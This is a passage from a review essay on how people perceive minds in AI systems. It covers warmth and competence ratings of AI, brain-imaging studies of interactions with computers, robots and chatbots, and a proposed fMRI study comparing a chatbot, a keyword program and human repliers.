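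Jack, Dawson and Norr's stories suggest that a person can seem competent and still prompt less of the brain activity that usually accompanies thinking about minds. The accountant they likened to a machine seems cold but is presumably good at his job, and such descriptions reduced activity in the social network. This does not refute the stereotype content model, because the stories described individuals and did not invoke a stereotype about a group.

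If people also overlook the minds of envied groups, low warmth and low competence could still make overlooking a mind more likely, but they would not be the whole explanation. To test whether they do, a researcher could describe the same shop owner as a member of either the majority or an envied minority, ask participants to write about his day, and count the references to his thoughts and feelings.

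### Where people place AI systems

An AI system that seems capable but indifferent to people resembles the accountant more than the homeless man. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine online studies of such impressions, with 3,300 participants. In one, 154 people rated real systems on five-point scales. In another, 1,040 people played a game for money with an AI co-player, which they also rated.

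| Type of system | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Game competitors, such as chess programs | 3.65 | 2.66 |
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri | 3.68 | 3.11 |
| Recommender systems, such as Netflix's | 3.27 | 2.70 |
| AI co-player in the money game | 3.43 | 2.72 |

Most systems fell in the competent but cold quadrant, which the stereotype content model associates with envy. Virtual assistants scored just above the midpoint on warmth, so they are better described as competent and mildly warm.

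The causes of these judgments resembled those for human groups. People rated a system as warmer if its interests seemed to match their own, much as they rate a group as warmer if it doesn't seem to compete with them. Perceived autonomy predicted competence ratings more strongly than status did. In an experiment with 903 participants, describing systems as able to act without a prompt raised perceived autonomy from 2.80 to 3.42, and participants who perceived more autonomy also perceived more competence.

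The money game tested both causes with a working system. In each of two rounds, the participant and the AI each received ten tokens and chose how many to give away. Every token given was worth five to the other player, so

own reward = 10 − tokens given + 5 × tokens received.

The researchers had trained three versions of the AI, whose rewards depended to different degrees on how well the human did. Before the outcome of the game was clear, warmth ratings rose from 2.26 for the version least aligned with the player's interests to 3.08 for the most aligned. Competence ratings were higher when the AI acted without waiting for a prompt (3.68 against 3.36). People who saw the AI as warmer gave it more tokens in the first round, while competence ratings did not predict their first choice.

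These ratings cover systems that most people knew before chatbots based on large language models became common. Newer ratings put these chatbots elsewhere on the map. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated language models about as warm as other humans and significantly more competent. *The silicon service spectrum* found that people perceived chatbots mainly in terms of warmth and competence, and that moderately competent ones seemed warmest. AI therefore has no single place on the map, and a system's place can change with what it does and whose interests it appears to serve.

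### Why a place on the map is not enough

These ratings would predict the brain's response to AI only if mPFC activation depended on perceived warmth and competence. In that case, a competent but cold AI system should activate the mPFC, as photographs of rich people and business professionals, who fall in the same quadrant, did in 2006. A chatbot that seems both warm and competent should activate it too, as photographs of middle-class people and athletes did.

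The 2006 experiment on objects shows a flaw in this argument. A space shuttle fell in the same quadrant as athletes, and a cemetery in the same quadrant as elderly people, but neither kind of object produced a detectable mPFC response. Only money and a sports car did, and Harris and Fiske attributed that small response to participants thinking of the owner. If they are right, the quadrant something falls in predicts the mPFC response only when people already see it as a person.

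This matches the order Fiske proposed in 2009, in which people first categorize someone as human and assume a mind, and only then judge warmth and competence. The first step is rarely in doubt for a homeless man, but it is the main question for an AI system. Ratings of warmth and competence do not answer that question because, according to Abele and colleagues, people also rate animals and corporations on these dimensions. People can also judge some kinds of competence without assuming a mind. They might call a washing machine reliable, just as one of McKee and colleagues' participants called a system "quite reliable most of the time for most basic tasks".

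McKee and colleagues asked about minds separately. In a study of 30 people, participants were more inclined to say that AI systems had intentions and "a mind of its own" than that ordinary tools with similar uses did. But the question itself may have prompted the thought, so the answers do not show whether people attribute minds to these systems spontaneously. Tsourgianni and Harris (2023), in *AI Perception*, likewise tested the stereotype content model alongside a separate model of mind perception, using AI systems that ranged from drones to programs that write poems.

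The object experiment doesn't show that AI systems fail to engage the mPFC. It was small, and a picture of a space shuttle is very different from a system that answers questions and appears to pursue goals. Researchers also selected the objects by the emotions they evoked, while McKee and colleagues placed AI systems by ratings of warmth and competence. The two methods can give different results, since a chess program can seem competent and cold without evoking envy.

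Even a clear response to an AI system would not show whose mind the viewer was thinking about. A viewer may think of a rich owner when looking at a stack of money, and of the company that built a chatbot when looking at the chatbot. McKee and colleagues propose that a system's perceived status may reflect its developers, and people may find a system warmer if they share its developers' values. A viewer who distrusts a chatbot because of its maker may be thinking about human intentions without attributing any to the chatbot.

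## What brain scans of people facing robots and AI systems can show

Brain scans might show whether people spontaneously treat an AI system as having a mind, which ratings of warmth and competence do not. Researchers have scanned people facing machines for more than twenty years. For most of that time, they were studying what happens in the brain when people deal with each other, and used a computer for comparison because it could play the same games as a human opponent. The machines have included a lottery, a talking robot and a language model, and participants were often wrong about what they were facing.

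### Games against people, computers and robots

Gallagher and colleagues (2002) had participants play rock-paper-scissors, in which a player gains by guessing the opponent's next move. They told participants that the opponent was the experimenter in some rounds and a computer in others. *The Neuroscience of Human and Artificial Intelligence Presence* (Harris, 2023) reviews this and 44 similar experiments, and reports that only one region, in the mPFC, responded more to the supposed human. No region responded more to the computer. Some participants understood the computer's strategy, while at least one found it "baffling".

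Krach and colleagues (2008) had participants play the prisoner's dilemma with a person, a robot that looked like a small child, a robot that did not look human, and a computer. In this game, a player does best by betraying a cooperative partner, but both players do badly if both betray. Participants had more fun with more humanlike partners and thought them more intelligent. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction and in an area near the midline of the frontal lobe rose with the partner's human likeness. Krach and colleagues placed the frontal area in the superior medial frontal gyrus, but Harris assigns it to the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the temporoparietal junction than about the mPFC.

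Chaminade and colleagues (2012) again used rock-paper-scissors, with three supposed opponents: a person, a robot with artificial intelligence, and a computer that chose at random. The person produced more activity than the computer in both the mPFC and the right temporoparietal junction, but more than the robot only in the right temporoparietal junction. With fewer than 20 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between person and robot in the mPFC. In a 2015 experiment by Chaminade and colleagues, the mPFC responded more to a person than to a robot.

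Harris notes that in many such games, a computer also made the moves for the supposed human. This is a strength, because the opponents then differed mainly in what participants believed about them. But believing that a person was choosing also gave participants a reason to plan, which they would not have against a program they thought chose at random. The extra brain activity could reflect that planning.

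McDonald and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem with a video game based on penalty shots. Their computer goalkeeper imitated human play, so participants had to outwit it too. Before play began, the dorsal mPFC still responded more when participants learned that the next opponent would be a person. The temporoparietal junction responded more during play.

People may not need the mPFC for this kind of thinking. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) report that people with damage to the region were still capable of higher-order reasoning about other players' thinking, such as considering what another player expects. This agrees with the evidence from G.T., the stroke patient.

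### How Harris connects machines with dehumanized groups

Harris's review uses one theory to explain how people perceive AI and dehumanized groups. People cannot perceive another mind directly, so they have to infer that it is there, which Harris calls an act of imagination. They can withhold this inference from a human being, which is dehumanized perception, or make it about a machine, which is anthropomorphism. Harris's example of anthropomorphism is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who talked with the company's language model LaMDA and claimed in 2022 that it was sentient.

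This theory changes how Harris interprets the comparison between humans and machines. In 2006, Harris and Fiske took a weak mPFC response as a sign that viewers were not thinking about a mind. In the review, Harris assumes that people infer mental states for a computer opponent too. Subtracting the response to the computer from the response to a person should then remove mental-state inference and leave whatever is specific to human company, which Harris calls human presence. A weaker mPFC response to a computer would therefore not necessarily mean less mind perception, as it would under the 2006 interpretation.

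To choose between these views, researchers need to know whether participants attributed thoughts to the machine. Lee and Harris (2014) measured something close to this, the attribution of traits, in an investment game with human partners and computer algorithms, which appeared as named geometric shapes. Participants attributed traits to both kinds of partner equally. The anterior cingulate cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus responded more to humans, but the mPFC did not. This fits the older view, in which the mPFC response tracks mind perception. However, failing to find a difference is weak evidence, and people may attribute a trait such as competence to something without thinking it has a mind.

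The difference in the mPFC appears in many of the 45 experiments, but far from all. Thirty of them involved games or other decisions, and in about half of these, some part of the mPFC responded more to humans or was more strongly connected with other regions. Trust games gave especially weak results. In one, the mPFC responded more to human partners only in the six most trusting participants, and in two others, no brain region responded differently to people and computers.

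The machine produced more activity in 3 of the 30 experiments on decisions, but in 9 of the 15 on perception, where participants mostly watched or listened to robots, avatars or computer-generated faces. Harris concludes that a machine with a body or face tends to produce extra activity somewhere in the brain, while one without a body usually does not.

In two studies, the extra activity was in the mPFC itself. Delgado and colleagues (2008) had participants bid in an auction against either a person or a lottery run by a computer, and part of the mPFC responded more to the lottery. Wang and Quadflieg (2015) showed participants a human with either a robot or another human, and asked whether one was helping the other. Both the dorsal and the ventral mPFC responded more to the pairs with a robot, even though participants thought the robots less intelligent and less capable of emotion. Participants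 also found the scenes with robots eerier and less believable, so they may have been puzzling over them.

A stronger response to humans also has possible explanations other than mind perception. Harris points out that people care what a human opponent thinks of them, and that moral rules apply mainly between people. *Brain bases of real time social interaction* notes that human partners, unlike computers, activate key parts of the brain's reward system. Since the mPFC also responds to value, its stronger response to humans may simply reflect that people find human company more rewarding.

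Harris concludes that people perceive AI systems as agents but do not yet process them as human. An important limitation is that Harris searched the literature in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nearly all the machines in the studies were opponents, robots or faces that could not hold a conversation. Harris also regrets that researchers have nearly always used AI as a baseline for studying humans, and suggests using humans as a baseline for studying AI.

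*Reduced engagement within social brain architecture* (2026), a meta-analysis, also found less activity overall in social brain regions when people interact with artificial agents than with humans. It pools the brain coordinates where experiments found their strongest differences. Experiments that found no difference have no such coordinates, so the method can show where differences occur but not how often experiments find no difference.

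### Conversations with a robot

Rauchbauer and colleagues (2019) used conversation instead of games. Twenty-five participants each had 24 one-minute conversations in the scanner, half with a person and half with a robot that had a humanlike face, glasses and a wig. The researchers told participants the conversations were about images for an advertising campaign promoting fruit and vegetables. They believed the robot was speaking autonomously, but the human partner chose its words from a limited set of phrases.

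Hogenhuis and Hortensius (2022), in *Domain-specific and domain-general neural network engagement during human–robot interactions*, reanalysed the scans of 22 people. By Harris's account, interacting with a person produced more activity in the temporal poles and other regions linked to social thinking. It is unclear whether the mPFC was among them, because Harris includes it in a table of results but names the posterior cingulate cortex instead in the text. Interacting with a robot produced more activity in the insula and in areas that process sights and sounds.

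It is hard to compare a person with a robot. The robot looked and sounded different, and its replies came from a short list. Participants may have thought less about its mind because they believed it was a machine, or because its limited replies gave them less to think about.

The content of the conversation could also affect brain activity. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same recordings, sorting the speech by whether the partner was human or robot, whether the participant was speaking or listening, and whether a sentence referred to mental states. This design can separate the effect of the partner from the effect of talking about thoughts and feelings, which people may do more with a person.

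### Conversations with language models

Language models avoid some of these difficulties because they can answer almost anything and have no face or body to match. *From robots to chatbots* adds that the lack of a body rules out some established measures, such as brain responses to watching someone move, but that chatbots are now fast and accurate enough for researchers to study brain activity during a real conversation.

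The most informative study so far gave participants the same partner under two descriptions. Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* describes scanning 23 people at Princeton University during 40 spoken conversations each. Before every conversation, participants learned the topic and whether they would be talking to a human or an AI system. Metzgar's *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds?* adds that the supposed humans were called Sam and Casey, the AI systems were called ChatGPT and Gemini, and each conversation lasted two and a half minutes. In reality, every partner was a language model with the same instructions to pretend to be human.

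In an early analysis of 15 participants, the label alone changed how people felt about the conversation. On average, they rated the quality of conversations with "humans" at 3.04 and those with "AI" at 2.82 (p = .0008), and rated how connected they felt at 2.72 and 2.40 (p = .0002). They also described differences between partners that were really the same. One participant said that chatbots repeated phrases, and another said they could "almost feel" the humans pausing to think.

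The remark about pauses is a good example of mind perception, because the participant took silence as a sign of thought when the partner was supposedly human. But Metzgar had asked participants whether they noticed differences between humans and chatbots, so the remark does not show that this participant was thinking about the pauses at the time.

Participants' speech in the conversations is closer to an unprompted measure. Across all 23 people, they spoke more words to supposed humans (p = .026) but used more phrases about mental states with supposed AI systems (p = .035). The second result is the opposite of what one would expect if people ignored the minds of machines, but the evidence is weak. Metzgar tested 12 features of language, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would make at least one significant 46 per cent of the time. The count also does not show whose thoughts the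 phrases describe, so someone who says "I think" more often to ChatGPT may not be attributing any thoughts to it.

Metzgar predicted that the mPFC, temporoparietal junction and superior temporal sulcus would respond more to partners labelled human. The work is still being prepared for publication. A difference would be easier to interpret than in the robot experiments, because neither the partner's voice nor its abilities could explain it. Some ambiguity would remain, because a language model's replies depend on what the participant says, so people who talk more to Sam than to ChatGPT will get different answers from Sam. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because people might be considering the minds of both partners or of neither. With 23 participants, the study also has 80 per cent power only for differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

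By contrast, an experiment by Wei and colleagues (2023), which Metzgar cites, varied the real source of the text and gave no label. Participants read chats written by people or by chatbots of an earlier generation, and could not reliably tell them apart. Activity in the dorsal mPFC and the right temporoparietal junction still differed between the two. This suggests that the words themselves can affect the response, whatever the reader believes about their source. However, participants had to judge who had written each chat, which invited them to think about the writer.

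Other researchers have begun to study children. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, measured young children's brain activation as they used a chatbot based on a language model, and examined whether a parent's presence made a difference. *Lower engagement of cognitive control, attention, modulation networks and lower creativity* compared 15 children aged six and seven with 16 adults as they made up ideas with ChatGPT for five minutes in the scanner. That study examined attention, mental control and creativity, so it offers little evidence about mind perception, but it shows that children as young as six can talk to a language model during a scan.

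### Robots and homeless people on the same scales

None of these experiments compared a machine with a member of a low-low group. Bruneau and colleagues came closest, because their participants rated ten groups, including robots and homeless people, on scales from 0 to 20 while in the scanner.

| Scale | Robots | Homeless people | Stronger response if activity rises with this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
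| Humanity | 10.95 | 15.80 | Homeless people |
| Liking | 13.78 | 10.01 | Robots |
| Similarity to self | 8.34 | 6.63 | Robots |

Participants thought robots were less human than homeless people, but liked robots more and felt more similar to them. They rated robots as slightly more similar to themselves than surgeons (8.06). The mPFC should therefore respond more strongly to homeless people if its response tracks perceived humanity, but more strongly to robots if it tracks similarity. A stronger response to robots might show only that they seemed more familiar or appealing, but researchers who took the mPFC as an index of mind perception would conclude that people see more of a mind in a robot than in a homeless person.

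The difference in similarity is uncertain. If participants' ratings of robots and homeless people were unrelated, the differences would have t values of about 4.0 for humanity, 2.7 for liking and 1.2 for similarity. With 24 participants, the first two would be significant and the third would not. A brain response that tracks liking would also be higher for robots than for homeless people, so this comparison could not distinguish similarity from liking.

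Bruneau and colleagues left robots out of their comparison of brain responses to animals, low-status humans and high-status humans. Their supplementary material lists the average response to every group, so other researchers could check how the groups rank by mPFC response. But participants were judging the word "robots", and some may have pictured a factory arm while others pictured a friendly film character.

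### Response, belief and fact

People can respond to a machine as if it had a mind without believing that it has one. Harris and Fiske cite a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which participants inferred intentions from the movements of simple shapes. Harris and Fiske suggest that such inferences require a belief in an inner life, "if only temporarily". Someone who watches a triangle chase a circle may briefly see a bully and a victim, then say if asked that triangles have no feelings.

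People can respond to a machine as if it had a mind without holding a considered belief that it is conscious. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* proposes that eye contact may lead people to treat an on-screen character as having intentions even when they believe that AI controls it. Metzgar notes that people are polite to computers and hesitate to switch off robots.

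People's considered beliefs also vary with who is asked and how. All 15 participants in Metzgar's early analysis said that current chatbots have no mind and are not conscious. Yet in a survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), two thirds of American adults attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and those who used it more often attributed more. People may express doubts on a graded scale that they can't express in a yes-or-no answer. Researchers have to ask people what they believe, since a scan does not distinguish a passing impression from a settled opinion.

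A scan alone also cannot show what caused the response. When McDonald and colleagues announced a human opponent, the dorsal mPFC responded before the opponent had done anything, so the announcement was enough to produce the response. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the question about the writer may have produced some of the activity. To make a claim about AI equivalent to Harris and Fiske's claim about homeless people, researchers would need to observe the response without asking participants about a mind or telling them to expect one.

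A viewer's brain response can't show whether a machine really has a mind, because the response can be wrong in both directions. People reportedly show little mPFC response to homeless people, who do have minds, and they describe moving shapes as if the shapes had minds.

Metzgar's study presented the same language model sometimes as a human named Sam and sometimes as ChatGPT. Suppose the social-cognition network responded strongly to Sam and weakly to ChatGPT. If that response showed how much of a mind the model had, the model would have more of a mind whenever participants thought it was human. A scan of the user also measures the effects of the system's name, its manner and the user's expectations, so evidence about a system's mind has to come from the system.

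### A study of spontaneous mind perception of AI

Comparing AI systems with humans shows whether people respond less to AI, but they could respond less and still attribute a good deal of mind to it. A better study would also compare an AI system with a program that hardly anyone credits with a mind. Participants could lie in the scanner and read short exchanges in which somebody asks for everyday advice and receives a reply. The researchers would attribute each reply to one of four sources:

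- a person
- a homeless person
- an AI chatbot
- a simple program that matches keywords to stock answers

Every reply would come from a pool prepared in advance, so the same words could appear under all four descriptions for different participants. People would write half of the replies and a language model would write the other half. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* provides a model for this design. It varied both the real source of a conversation and the source participants believed it had, and found that AI created more closeness than humans did, but only when it was labelled as human. As in that study, the researchers would have to deceive some participants and explain the deception afterwards.

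Participants would first read replies with no stated source, which would show how they respond to the text alone. The descriptions of the source would come later, because telling someone "this is a human" may itself prompt thoughts about a mind. Throughout, participants would press a button whenever a reply mentioned a number, which would keep them reading without asking them to judge anyone.

The researchers could also test the similarity explanation directly. In a preregistered experiment, *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* used participants' answers to a personality questionnaire to make a language model imitate either their own personality or its opposite. Some of the replies in the new study could come from such models. If activity in the ventral mPFC depends on similarity, it should be higher for replies from the matching personality, whichever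 source the researchers name. After the scan, participants would rate how much they liked each reply, which would help to separate mind perception from value.

To avoid circular analysis, the researchers would locate the social-cognition network with a separate task at the end of the session. Participants could read stories about people with mistaken beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Both kinds describe something false, but only the belief stories involve a mind. The main analysis would compare activity in the mPFC, the temporoparietal junction and the superior temporal sulcus between the chatbot and keyword program conditions.

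The behavioural check would come from Harris and Fiske's 2011 experiment. After the scan, participants would see some of the exchanges again and describe each in a few lines. Raters who did not know the stated source would count every word, hostile or kind, that attributed a thought, feeling or motive to the replier. Last, the researchers would ask participants whether they had believed the stated sources, whether they think chatbots have minds, and whether they had been thinking of the people who built the chatbot.

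For a comparison within the same people, the sample size for 90 per cent power at the .05 threshold is roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d²,

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.3, this gives about 117 people. Showing that any difference is smaller than 0.3, which takes a separate equivalence test, requires about 120. A study of 140 would allow for people who move too much in the scanner.

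| Chatbot compared with the keyword program | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| More network activity and more mental-state words | People spontaneously attribute some mind to the chatbot |
| More network activity, no more mental-state words | The activity reflects something else, such as interest or value |
| No more network activity, more mental-state words | The scan misses mind perception, or the writing task prompted it |
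| No more of either, and the difference is reliably below 0.3 | People attribute little mind to the chatbot in this setting |

Including a homeless person would connect the study to the 2006 experiment. If the chatbot produced more network activity and more mental-state words than the homeless person, this would directly support Harris and Fiske's contrast between people who talk to their computers and people who avoid a beggar's eyes. The researchers could also compare daily chatbot users with people who rarely use chatbots, to test whether the response changes with experience, as Harris suspects it might.
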